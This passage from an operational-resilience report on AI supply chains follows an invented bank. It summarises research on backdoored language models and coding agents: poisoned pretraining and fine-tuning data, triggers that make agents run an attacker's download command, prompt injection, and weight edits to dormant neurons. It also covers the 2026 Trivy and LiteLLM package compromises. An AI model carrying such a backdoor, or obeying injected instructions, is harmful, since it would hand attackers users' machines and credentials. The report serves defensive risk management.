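Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, the harm can change long after training. The researchers then put each model through three stages of post-training on clean data to make it a working agent.

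One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally in that company's work. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the folder name and 10.5% with the rare string.

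A success rate as low as 8% on a single try could produce the 92.7%, so that figure doesn't mean the attack worked on nine tries out of ten. It is still a reasonable measure of the danger to a company whose agents encounter the trigger many times a day.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. The backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the folder name, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

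Graf and colleagues found the opposite for opinions about companies, which larger models lost more easily. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting the false rule about the trigger. A mild preference may be easier to remove because ordinary assistant training includes many conversations about products and companies. Neither team trained a model close to the size of today's leading systems, so both trends may change at larger scale.

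The strong result also required a poison share of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries per prompt, in a single training run. So a few hundred web pages can probably make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but there is still no evidence that so few could hijack an agent.

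### Bought and contracted data

Developers often pay outside contractors to write or label the examples they use for fine-tuning. These datasets are much smaller than the web data used in pretraining, and the developer may assume that someone at the contractor has read them. To tamper with them, an attacker would need a job at the contractor or an employee's password. Souly and colleagues mention this route but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning.

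To test what happens when poisoned examples get into fine-tuning data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Most of the examples taught it to refuse harmful requests, but the poisoned ones taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through the company's public service. A customer therefore can't count on buying more clean data to offset poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and scored about the same on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

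Suppose the invented bank pays a contractor to confirm fraud reports, and a bribed employee there marks 250 fraudulent payments as genuine. All 250 have the same unusual phrase in the payment reference, a field the fraud model reads. They make up less than 0.0003% of the 90 million training records, so the share of fraud labels hardly changes. After Sunday's training, the model may treat the phrase as a sign that a payment is safe. If it does, and thieves put the phrase on 100 of each day's 1,000 frauds, the bank lets through 80 that it would otherwise have stopped and loses another €40,000 a day.

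The bank's own test could hide the problem. If some of the 250 payments end up in the test data, the model will pass them as genuine, the false labels will agree, and the test will count each one as a correct answer. (The number 250 is only borrowed from the language-model experiments. A fraud model is a different kind of model and might need far fewer bad labels or far more.)

### Retrieval indexes

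Anyone who can edit a document in a retrieval index can poison the index without training a model. At many organisations, hundreds of employees have that access. If the index also includes customers' emails or public web pages, outsiders can add text to it too.

Suppose somebody edits the bank's procedure for changing a supplier's account details and deletes the step requiring staff to phone the supplier first. The next employee who asks the language model about it gets the shortened procedure, perhaps with a link to a genuine bank document. The model has worked correctly, and its weights haven't changed. The edit harms people who ask about that subject until somebody corrects the document and updates the index. Poisoned training data is much harder to undo, because its effects remain in the weights until the bank retrains or replaces the model.

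An attacker can also hide instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if the user had written them. This is called prompt injection. A defender who controls what the model reads can at least look for such instructions. But if the model already has a backdoor, the material needs to contain only the trigger, which may look like a meaningless code.

In a controlled experiment of this kind, Hu and colleagues placed the rare string in a short piece of background material, such as an extract from a support ticket or a log, and attached it to a harmless task. The poisoned 4-billion-weight model issued the malicious command on 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries, while models trained without poison never did so on the same prompts. The researchers attached the material directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a search of a real index would find it.

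### Shared models and altered weights

Organisations that want an open-weight model often download a version that a stranger has fine-tuned or compressed and posted on a public website. For years the main worry was that a model file could contain a program that runs when someone opens it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that safer file formats and scanners address only that danger. They don't examine how the model behaves in use, so a backdoor stored in the weights gets past them.

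In November 2026, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues from Northeastern University and Microsoft tested such backdoors in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, to work as coding agents. When an agent came across the trigger in a project's files, it was meant to delete the user's work, leak every command the user typed, or let the attacker connect to the computer.

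The results depended heavily on the amount of poison. The leaking attack never worked on software projects unlike those in the training data when the poison equaled 10% or less of the clean examples. With a base of about 2,400 examples, 10% is roughly 240 poisoned ones, close to the number that was enough to cause gibberish in pretraining. At 25%, the three attacks succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials on unfamiliar projects, and at 50%, they succeeded in 84% to 95%. An attacker who slips a few examples into another company's data would struggle to reach such levels, but one who fine-tunes a model and gives it away can use any amount of poison.

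The poisoning made both models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. A short round of further training repaired much of this damage without removing the backdoor, which then worked in 96.2% of trials on the smaller model. After this training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on one standard test, compared with 31.0% for the original, so someone choosing by that score would have picked the backdoored version. The comparison was uneven because the original had no extra training. The larger model scored 36.5% on the same test, below the 40.9% of its original.

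The backdoor also worked, though less often, in coding tools that the researchers hadn't used in the poisoned examples. It succeeded in about three-quarters of trials in one tool, and in another it succeeded in 37% of trials with the smaller model and 63% with the larger. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both make coding agents run an attacker's code.

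An attacker who can write to a model file may not need to train anything. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, altered a few of a model's neurons, the small processing units that its weights connect, so that the model would produce a malicious command when a trigger appeared. They chose dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's normal output. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. After using 23 examples to adjust the edit, they got the command in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

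A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to control. The same method worked 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The edited model scored close to the original on one standard test of mathematics and one of command-line work. A detector that examined only the weights caught 91.4% of edited files but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

This attack matters even to organisations that never download a stranger's model. An insider could make the edit. An outsider could also get the access needed by breaking into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. It may not take rare expertise, though, since Zeng and colleagues credit an AI coding agent, Claude Code, with discovering the central idea on its own in February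 2026.

The harm a backdoored model can do depends on its permissions. The bank's language model only answers questions, so a malicious command would appear as a strange line of text on an employee's screen. If the bank later turned the model into an agent that could run commands with an engineer's permissions, the same command could let an attacker reach everything the engineer can.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

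Attacks through software packages have already happened on a large scale, and they require no knowledge of machine learning. The breach at Mercor, the training-data supplier, was the last step in a chain of compromises that Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces back to a security tool.

On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known weaknesses. They also took over an add-on that runs Trivy automatically whenever developers build their software, and redirected 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. Projects that had asked for an older version of the add-on received the attackers' code, which searched the build machines for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

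Over the next few days the attackers used stolen credentials to get into other projects and steal more. A self-spreading program infected dozens of packages for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. By 23 March the attackers had reached tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

LiteLLM, which ran Trivy in its own build process, was compromised next. The project has said that the attack probably began with Trivy, according to TechInformed. On 24 March, somebody used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python packages. These versions bypassed the project's normal release process, so checks there could not have stopped them.

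Both tampered versions of LiteLLM collected passwords, cloud credentials and database logins, and installed a program that could fetch further instructions. One version did this whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged copy were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its components, so it didn't install the new releases.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, Nolan reported. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A Mercor spokesperson declined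 to say whether the breach was connected to these claims, or whether anyone had accessed or taken customers' or contractors' data, TechInformed reported.

None of these accounts reports that anyone altered training data, but this is only weak reassurance because they date from early in the investigation. Nolan's report appeared on 2 April, nine days after the malicious releases. A thief who can copy a dataset with a stolen password may also be able to change it. Any customer that received data from Mercor after 24 March had good reason to compare it with earlier deliveries before training on it.

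The bank could be caught in the same way. In this example, its training job would have missed the malicious releases, because it runs on Sundays and 24 March was a Tuesday. But a developer who updated LiteLLM on a laptop that day might have given the attacker the password to the store of fraud labels. Weeks later, after the bank had removed the bad package, the attacker could then change labels from what looked like a legitimate account.

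Similar attacks continued through the year. On 18 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents had appeared on PyPI. They stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for services that developers use to build and release software.

### Hardware

Tampering with hardware usually takes more access than the other attacks. An attacker would have to reach a chip during manufacture or delivery, get into the data centre, or take over the low-level software that controls the machine. The tampering would change the calculation itself, so the answers could be wrong even if the stored data and the original model file were intact.

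The closest evidence comes from the fault-injection experiments described earlier, which showed that corrupted calculations can ruin a training run. However, the researchers imitated accidental defects. They measured overall damage to the model and didn't try to make it give a particular wrong answer, as an attacker might.

Sabotage is a more plausible use for a tampered chip than making a model give a particular answer, since an attacker who wanted that would generally find it easier to steal a password and edit the model file. A tampered chip in a cloud provider's machine could spoil the work of every customer who rented that machine, and engineers who traced the errors to the chip would probably assume it was an ordinary defective part.

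## Mapping dependencies, legal duties and limits on failure

After the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, an organisation with an up-to-date list of its software packages could find out in minutes whether it used LiteLLM, while one without such a list had to search every server and laptop. The list is part of an inventory, a record of everything an AI service depends on. An organisation also needs the inventory to work out which laws apply to each component and how much failure it can accept. The invented bank's figures are again illustrative.

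### Building the inventory

An inventory should start from services, because a list of servers doesn't show which servers matter. In July 2026 Shelby proposed the AI Resilience Framework, a method for adding AI to firms' existing resilience work. Its first step is to identify every AI component that each important service relies on. A component may be the firm's own, part of a purchased product, or an outside model used over the internet.

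One of the bank's important services is sending customers' money safely. Staff map what this service depends on by working backwards from the decision to hold or release a payment. The decision depends on a score, the score depends on the features and the model file, the model file depends on Sunday's training, and the training depends on the labels. Staff record where each component comes from, who can change it, and who owns it. The owner is a named person with the authority to take the component out of use at any hour.

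| Component (illustrative) | Source | Who can change it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud labels, last 90 days | Analysts and an outside contractor | Analysts one at a time; three named people in bulk | Head of fraud operations |
| Feature pipeline | In-house code, fed by the payment systems and the mobile app | Data engineers and, indirectly, the app team | Head of data engineering |
| Fraud model file | Sunday's training job | The training job and two administrators | Head of modelling |
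| Software packages | PyPI and other public libraries | The packages' maintainers, or anyone who takes over their accounts | Head of software platforms |
| Training and screening machines | A cloud company | The cloud company and the bank's administrators | Head of infrastructure |

The entry for the feature pipeline could have prevented the fault in which the app began sending euros instead of cents. The app team had no reason to know that a fraud model read that field. With the link on record, the bank could require the team to warn the pipeline's owner before changing any format.

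A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. A model's entry typically gives its developer, version, licence, training data, a hash of its file, and the model it was fine-tuned from, if any. A dataset's entry gives its source and version, how people collected and labelled it, and any restrictions on its use. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, have fields for much of this. If researchers found a backdoor in the open-weight model that the bank uses, the bank could search these lists for every system built on it, including those that use fine-tuned versions with new names.

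Version numbers alone can mislead. A bill of materials that recorded only the version label of Trivy's add-on would not have changed when the attackers redirected the label, but a hash would have. The bank also needs a new entry for each Sunday's model, and its training software can write these entries automatically. Even a complete bill of materials describes where a model came from, not how it behaves, so a backdoored model can have an accurate entry.

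Shelby argues that inventories are often incomplete because firms don't notice when a supplier adds an AI model to a product or a team connects one to its own work. Shelby adds that the staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with the staff who keep services running. Both problems are plausible, but Shelby gives no figures for either.

The attacks of 2026 suggest other gaps. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy while building the software, so a list of the packages inside LiteLLM would not have included the scanner. The AI developers that bought data from Mercor depended on LiteLLM through their supplier, probably without knowing it. Old accounts and scheduled jobs, like the former contractor's, are easy to miss too. The bank can find omissions by comparing its inventory with supplier invoices, the packages installed on each machine, and network logs of connections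 to outside AI services.

### Sorting components by criticality and substitutability

Shelby's second step is to sort the components by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much a component contributes to an important service, and therefore how much damage its failure would do. Substitutability is how easily the firm could continue without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a simpler method, such as fixed rules or manual work, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable alternative.

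| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a limit for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor, and watch for the component spreading into critical services |
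| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

The bank's fraud model is highly critical because it scores every payment and stops €400,000 of fraud a day. The bank still has fixed rules that can hold large payments to new payees, so the model looks degradable and goes provisionally into Tier 2. In a similar example from Shelby, a firm replaces its transaction-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules, the model is in Tier 1. The tier can therefore depend on whether anybody still maintains the software that the model replaced.

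The language model goes into Tier 4 because employees could look up procedures themselves, and the bank could connect a different open-weight model to the same retrieval index after some testing. However, this placement assumes that the main danger is losing the model. If somebody tampers with a payment procedure in the index, a week of confident wrong answers could do far more harm than a week without the model. The bank should therefore treat the index as a separate, more critical component. It should also move the model to a more critical tier if the model becomes an agent that can run commands.

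The framework is a proposal, and Shelby applies it only to three stylised examples. There is no evidence yet that firms using it have fewer or shorter failures. The scales also rely on judgement, so two competent assessors might put the same model in different tiers. Shelby suggests that a score for the time and effort needed to replace a component would make the tiers less arbitrary.

### Setting an impact tolerance for wrong answers

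Firms usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time without service. Shelby's third step is to decide in advance when a deteriorating model counts as failed, even if it is still running. The bank might allow recall to stay below 70% for no more than one day.

The 70% should come from the harm that the bank can accept. Normal recall is 80%, and fraudsters attempt to steal €500,000 a day. If recall falls to *r*, the additional loss per day is

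€500,000 × (0.80 − *r*)

At 70% recall, this comes to €50,000 and 100 more victims a day. Suppose the board decides that €50,000 is the most additional fraud it can accept from one incident. The time available to fix the fault, in days, is then

*T* = 50,000 / (500,000 × (0.80 − *r*)) = 0.1 / (0.80 − *r*)

| Recall | Additional loss per day (illustrative) | Time until the loss reaches €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
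| 75% | €25,000 | 2 days |
| 72% | €40,000 | 30 hours |
| 70% | €50,000 | 1 day |
| 50% | €150,000 | 8 hours |
| 0% | €400,000 | 3 hours |

On its own, the rule of 70% for one day fits this budget poorly. It would let a model that caught nothing run for a full day and lose €400,000. It would also never apply to the app fault, which lowered recall to 75%, or to the bribed contractor's backdoor, which lowered it to 72%, so either could have continued for months. The bank therefore needs several limits that allow less time for worse failures.

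The bank must also be able to measure recall quickly enough to enforce its limits. It can do this with daily test payments. Suppose each day's batch includes 300 that closely imitate real fraud. If recall is still 80%, the measured figure will fall below 74% by chance on roughly one day in 200. If recall has fallen to 70%, the figure will be below 74% on more than nine days in ten. The bank could therefore set an alarm at 74%, a little above its limit. It can detect a total failure much sooner, with a few tests every hour. A model with 80% recall has only about a one in ten million chance of missing ten test frauds in a row.

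A fall to 75% is harder to confirm. Over two days and 600 tests, the expected drop of five percentage points is only about three times the typical chance variation, and by then the bank has used up its budget. Setting a separate limit for each channel would reveal the app fault within a day. If 30 of the 300 daily tests start in the app, the model normally catches about 24 of them, but with the fault it would catch about nine.

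A limit on recall also needs a limit on the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags, because a model that held every payment would have perfect recall. Suppose the fraud model normally flags 0.5% of genuine payments, or about 5,000 a day, and the bank's analysts can review twice that many. The bank could set the false positive limit at 1%. It would also keep an ordinary limit on downtime, perhaps that no payment waits more than two hours for a decision.

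These limits also determine the fraud model's tier. If the fixed rules catch half the fraud by value, the bank can rely on them for eight hours, minus the time it used up while the faulty model was running. If restoring a working model takes a day, the fixed rules can't keep the service within its tolerance, so the model belongs in Tier 1.

Setting such limits is harder for a model that a firm uses through a supplier's interface. As Shelby points out, the firm can't see inside the model, and the supplier may change the version without telling anyone. The firm can send test questions every day, but the answers may be its only evidence that the model has changed.

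### Dependence on a few suppliers

Shelby's last step is to add up the components each supplier provides. A supplier may provide nothing critical to any one service and still be critical to the firm as a whole. Suppose the same cloud company runs the bank's screening machines and stores its fraud labels, retrieval index and nightly snapshots. An outage there could stop the fraud model and block access to the copies the bank would need to restore it elsewhere.

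The bank depends less on the developer of its language model because it holds its own copy of the weights, which nobody can withdraw or alter remotely. A firm that rents a model can reduce its dependence by routing all requests through a layer of its own software, so engineers can change supplier without rewriting every application. Shelby recommends this, along with avoiding features that only one supplier offers.

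No firm can see how many others rely on the same supplier. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms share providers, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Britain and the EU have therefore begun to oversee some suppliers directly.

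The British Treasury designated the cloud companies Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These suppliers must manage risks to their most widely used services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Oversight doesn't extend to the rest of their business, and financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

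OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine, although some of the cloud companies sell access to AI models. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The EU had named 19 technology firms in November 2025, including the three largest cloud companies, and two months later British and European regulators agreed in outline to coordinate their oversight, as Insurance Journal reported in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The EU's authorities compiled their list partly from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, so regulators can miss dependencies that firms fail to record.

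### What the law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It doesn't single out AI, but as Shelby notes, it covers AI systems that support a financial service because they are information technology. The UK rules start from important services, while Article 15 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of individual high-risk systems.

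| | DORA | UK operational resilience rules | AI Act, Article 15 and related articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Most EU financial firms, with lighter duties for some small ones | Banks, insurers, payment firms and larger investment firms, among others | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Data integrity | Protect data from corruption, loss and unauthorised change | Consider scenarios in which critical data is corrupted or manipulated | Address attempts to tamper with training data or pre-trained components |
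| Risk assessment | Document systems and dependencies, and review the risks at least yearly | Map what each important service needs and set impact tolerances | Run a risk management process throughout the system's life |
| Detection | Detect unusual activity promptly, with alert thresholds | No detailed duty in these rules | Include measures to detect attacks on the model and its data, where appropriate |
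| Testing | Test important systems regularly | Test severe but plausible scenarios | Test before release and declare accuracy in the instructions |
| Suppliers | Keep a register of contracts, assess concentration and plan exits | Include suppliers in the map and remain responsible for the service | Make written agreements with most component suppliers |

DORA applies to all the bank's systems, and the UK rules would apply to any British bank that it owned. Neither sets a minimum recall or specifies how to measure recall. DORA requires firms to report major incidents, including those that damage the integrity of data. Altered fraud labels fit that description well, but data drift fits less easily because the records are accurate and nobody has interfered with them. A bank that relied on the legal definition of an incident could therefore miss a serious loss of recall.

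Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, include data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so Article 15 would cover a model that scored loan applicants. But the list specifically excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model falls outside the article. A language model that only answers employees' questions about policies also falls outside it.

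The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Retraining a credit model on fresh data probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but replacing it with a different kind of model might.

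Some duties did start on 2 August 2026. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies transparency as the main one, which includes telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking AI-generated content. Providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

The Act binds providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that built its own credit model would be both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the bank bought the model, most of the duties under Article 15 would fall on the seller, while the bank would have to follow the instructions and monitor the system.

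### Voluntary guidance from NIST

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires a firm to follow it. The institute's general Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing which systems it has. In December 2025 the institute published *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, a preliminary draft that applies this framework to AI. The draft covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI.

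The draft ranks each outcome as a high, moderate or foundational priority, and organisations may change the ranking to suit their risks and resources, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay Working Session 1 Cyber AI Profile* (2026). The bank retrains every week, so it could rank the protection of training data higher than the draft does. Neither DORA nor the AI Act offers a comparable list of priorities.

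The profile is unfinished. NIST held a workshop in January 2026 and three online sessions in April and May, and had planned to release a fuller public draft during the year. In mid-November its project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST now calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile*, short for "super intelligence". On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with comments open until 18 December. A firm can use these drafts as checklists, but it should expect names and priorities to change.

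### One programme or two

Shelby's main argument for extending existing programmes is that firms already have most of what they need. They know their important services, test them and report to an accountable senior manager. One register of AI components can supply evidence for DORA, the UK rules and the AI Act, while separate registers tend to become inconsistent. Timing also favours this approach, because the resilience rules already apply and Article 15 will not apply for at least a year.

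The case for a separate AI framework is that resilience teams may not know what to look for. A team used to outages could add the fraud model to its register, set a two-hour limit on downtime and consider the job finished. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that general lists of security activities were useful for cross-cutting protections but made it hard to judge which threats were covered. It recommended adding a description of the tasks at each stage of an AI system's life and a catalogue of attackers' methods. It also noted that NIST had about 1,000 detailed controls for ordinary cybersecurity and that nobody had an equivalent for AI. NIST is now adapting those controls to AI systems, which extends existing practice.

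Ee and colleagues were writing for developers of the most advanced models, who face risks that a bank's resilience programme was never meant to cover. One programme makes more sense for a bank, because a bad label, a stolen password and a cloud outage can all lower the same model's recall, and a single team has to decide when to stop using it. But the modelling staff must help set the limits and have the authority to declare them breached even while every server is running normally. Fairness and the explanation of decisions to customers can stay under a separate AI policy, because a model can be unfair without any disruption.

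## Estimating and ranking the risks

A bank's inventory lists what could fail, but staff still have to decide which failure to spend money on first. They describe each scenario and estimate how many times a year it will happen, how much it costs per day, and how many days will pass before somebody detects and repairs it. They then rank the scenarios and calculate how much each possible control would reduce the loss. The bank used as an example is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

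### From a scenario to a yearly loss

"Data tampering" is too vague to quantify. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (enterprise risk management), published in 2025, builds a scenario from four parts: an asset, a threat to it, a weakness the threat could exploit, and the consequence. At the bank, a thief might use a former contractor's still-open account to mark frauds as genuine in the label store, so that after Sunday's training the fraud model's recall falls from 80% to 60%.

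The expected annual loss is the average yearly cost of a scenario over the long run:

expected annual loss = events per year × loss per day × days per event

With recall at 60%, the bank loses an extra €100,000 a day. If staff expect such tampering once in five years and it lasts 23 days, the expected annual loss is 0.2 × €100,000 × 23 = €460,000.

| Scenario (illustrative) | Events per year | Loss per day | Days | Expected annual loss |
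|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error, such as a wrong unit | 2 | €25,000 | 10 | €500,000 |
| Tampering with labels | 0.2 | €100,000 | 23 | €460,000 |
| Model stops flagging anything | 0.5 | €400,000 | 0.25 | €50,000 |

The accidental error ranks first because it happens ten times as often as tampering, though it does a quarter as much damage per day. NIST likewise notes that a moderate event every week can outweigh a rare major one. The most alarming failure, in which the model stops flagging payments, ranks last because the bank would notice it within hours.

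The formula leaves out costs that don't grow with each day, such as investigators, lawyers and fines. If these came to €1 million per tampering incident, they would add €200,000 to the expected annual loss, however quickly the bank found the tampering.

Most of these inputs are judgements. NIST warns that people who estimate in a group tend to conform, and that they overrate threats they have recently read about. It suggests asking each expert separately.

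### What faster detection is worth

If the bank could find and repair the tampering in 3 days instead of 23, the expected annual loss would fall to 0.2 × €100,000 × 3 = €60,000. The bank could spend up to €400,000 a year on faster detection and break even on this scenario alone.

Shortening tampering by a day saves €20,000 a year, while shortening accidental errors by a day saves €50,000. If the same daily test payments also cut the duration of accidental errors from 10 days to 3, they would save another €350,000. The bank saves the full €750,000 only if the tests can detect both problems, and ordinary test payments would miss a backdoor like the bribed contractor's.

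Savings from different controls don't simply add up. If tighter permissions halved the frequency of tampering, they would save €230,000 a year on their own, but only €30,000 once the bank can end an incident in 3 days. The bank should recalculate the savings after choosing each control.

It should also check single incidents against its impact tolerance of €50,000 in additional fraud, because an expected annual loss of only €60,000 can come from incidents that each cost €300,000. Tampering that adds €100,000 of fraud a day reaches the tolerance in 12 hours.

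### Ranges and rare, ruinous losses

An estimate such as 0.2 tampering incidents a year is uncertain, so a Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single value with a range. It picks a random value from every range, calculates the loss for one simulated year, and repeats this many thousands of times.

For tampering, suppose the frequency lies anywhere between 0.05 and 0.35 events a year and the loss between €50,000 and €150,000 a day. Durations follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few incidents last much longer than most. Half of the incidents end within 14 days, one in twenty lasts more than 72 days, and the average is 23 days. For accidental errors, the ranges are one to three events a year and €10,000 to €40,000 a day. Half of them end within about 9 days, and one in twenty lasts more than 20 days.

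In each imaginary year the computer picks a frequency, draws a number of incidents that fits it (using a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events), and gives each incident its own daily loss and duration. Over enough years, the results settle close to these:

| Simulated result (illustrative) | Tampering | Accidental errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | €460,000 | €500,000 |
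| Years with no loss | 82% | 16% |
| Years with a loss above €1 million | 12% | 13% |
| Years with a loss above €5 million | 2% | practically none |
| Loss exceeded in one year out of 100 | about €8 million | about €1.9 million |

The averages haven't changed, but the two risks differ in how much their losses vary from year to year. Accidental errors are a fairly steady expense that the bank can budget for. Tampering costs nothing in most years and occasionally costs many times its average, so a bank with €5 million to spare could fail because of it, even though it ranked second. If faster detection shortened every tampering incident in proportion, to an average of 3 days, the one-in-100-year loss would fall from about €8 million to about €1 million. For a cautious board, that reduction may be a better reason to pay for faster detection than the saving of €400,000 a year.

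The €8 million depends heavily on the assumed tail. If every incident lasted exactly 23 days, the average would stay the same but the one-in-100-year loss would be about €4.7 million. The simulation also treats daily loss and duration as unrelated. Staff would probably notice a large fall in recall sooner than a small one, so the simulation somewhat overstates the worst losses.

### Red, amber and green

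Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix. Staff rate the likelihood and severity of each risk in words, and a grid converts each pair of ratings into a colour. In a simple version, an event is likely if it happens more than once in two years and severe if it costs more than €1 million. Events that are both likely and severe are red, those that are neither are green, and the rest are amber.

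Such a grid can put risks in the wrong order. An event that happens 0.4 times a year and costs €900,000 is green, although its expected annual loss is €360,000. One that happens 0.6 times a year and costs €150,000 is amber, with an expected annual loss of only €90,000.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that this is a general weakness. When more frequent events tend to be milder, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, because rating an uncertain loss takes judgement. The colours also cannot guide spending. Cutting the duration of the tampering at the bank from 23 days to 11 would save €240,000 a year, but the scenario would stay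 amber.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts these criticisms but replies that no tool ranks every pair of risks correctly. On this view, a matrix is meant to start discussion and separate urgent risks from those that can wait, and it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. Talbot, a practitioner who helped build a commercial risk-assessment product, thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix alone. To address them, Talbot recommends defining each risk and rating precisely and comparing the costs and benefits of controls in money.

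Talbot's defence of matrices as an aid to discussion is fair, but Talbot concedes Cox's point about spending, since those decisions rest on the comparison in money. Talbot is also too relaxed about scores, adding those for a risk's likelihood and severity and suggesting that multiplying them would work equally well for setting priorities. But a risk scored 1 and 5 ties with one scored 3 and 3 under addition, and loses by 5 to 9 under multiplication. The scores are ordinal, which means that they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with ranges and probability distributions.

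Matrices may not even be easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using imaginary flood risks. People did not always understand the risks better from a matrix than from a short paragraph of text. They understood the matrices better when the labels rose in the same way as the underlying values, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants in the first experiment were members of the British public, so trained risk managers might do better. The bank could reasonably show its board a matrix with labels like these, provided it uses the expected losses and the simulation to decide what to buy.

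### FAIR and NIST's guidance

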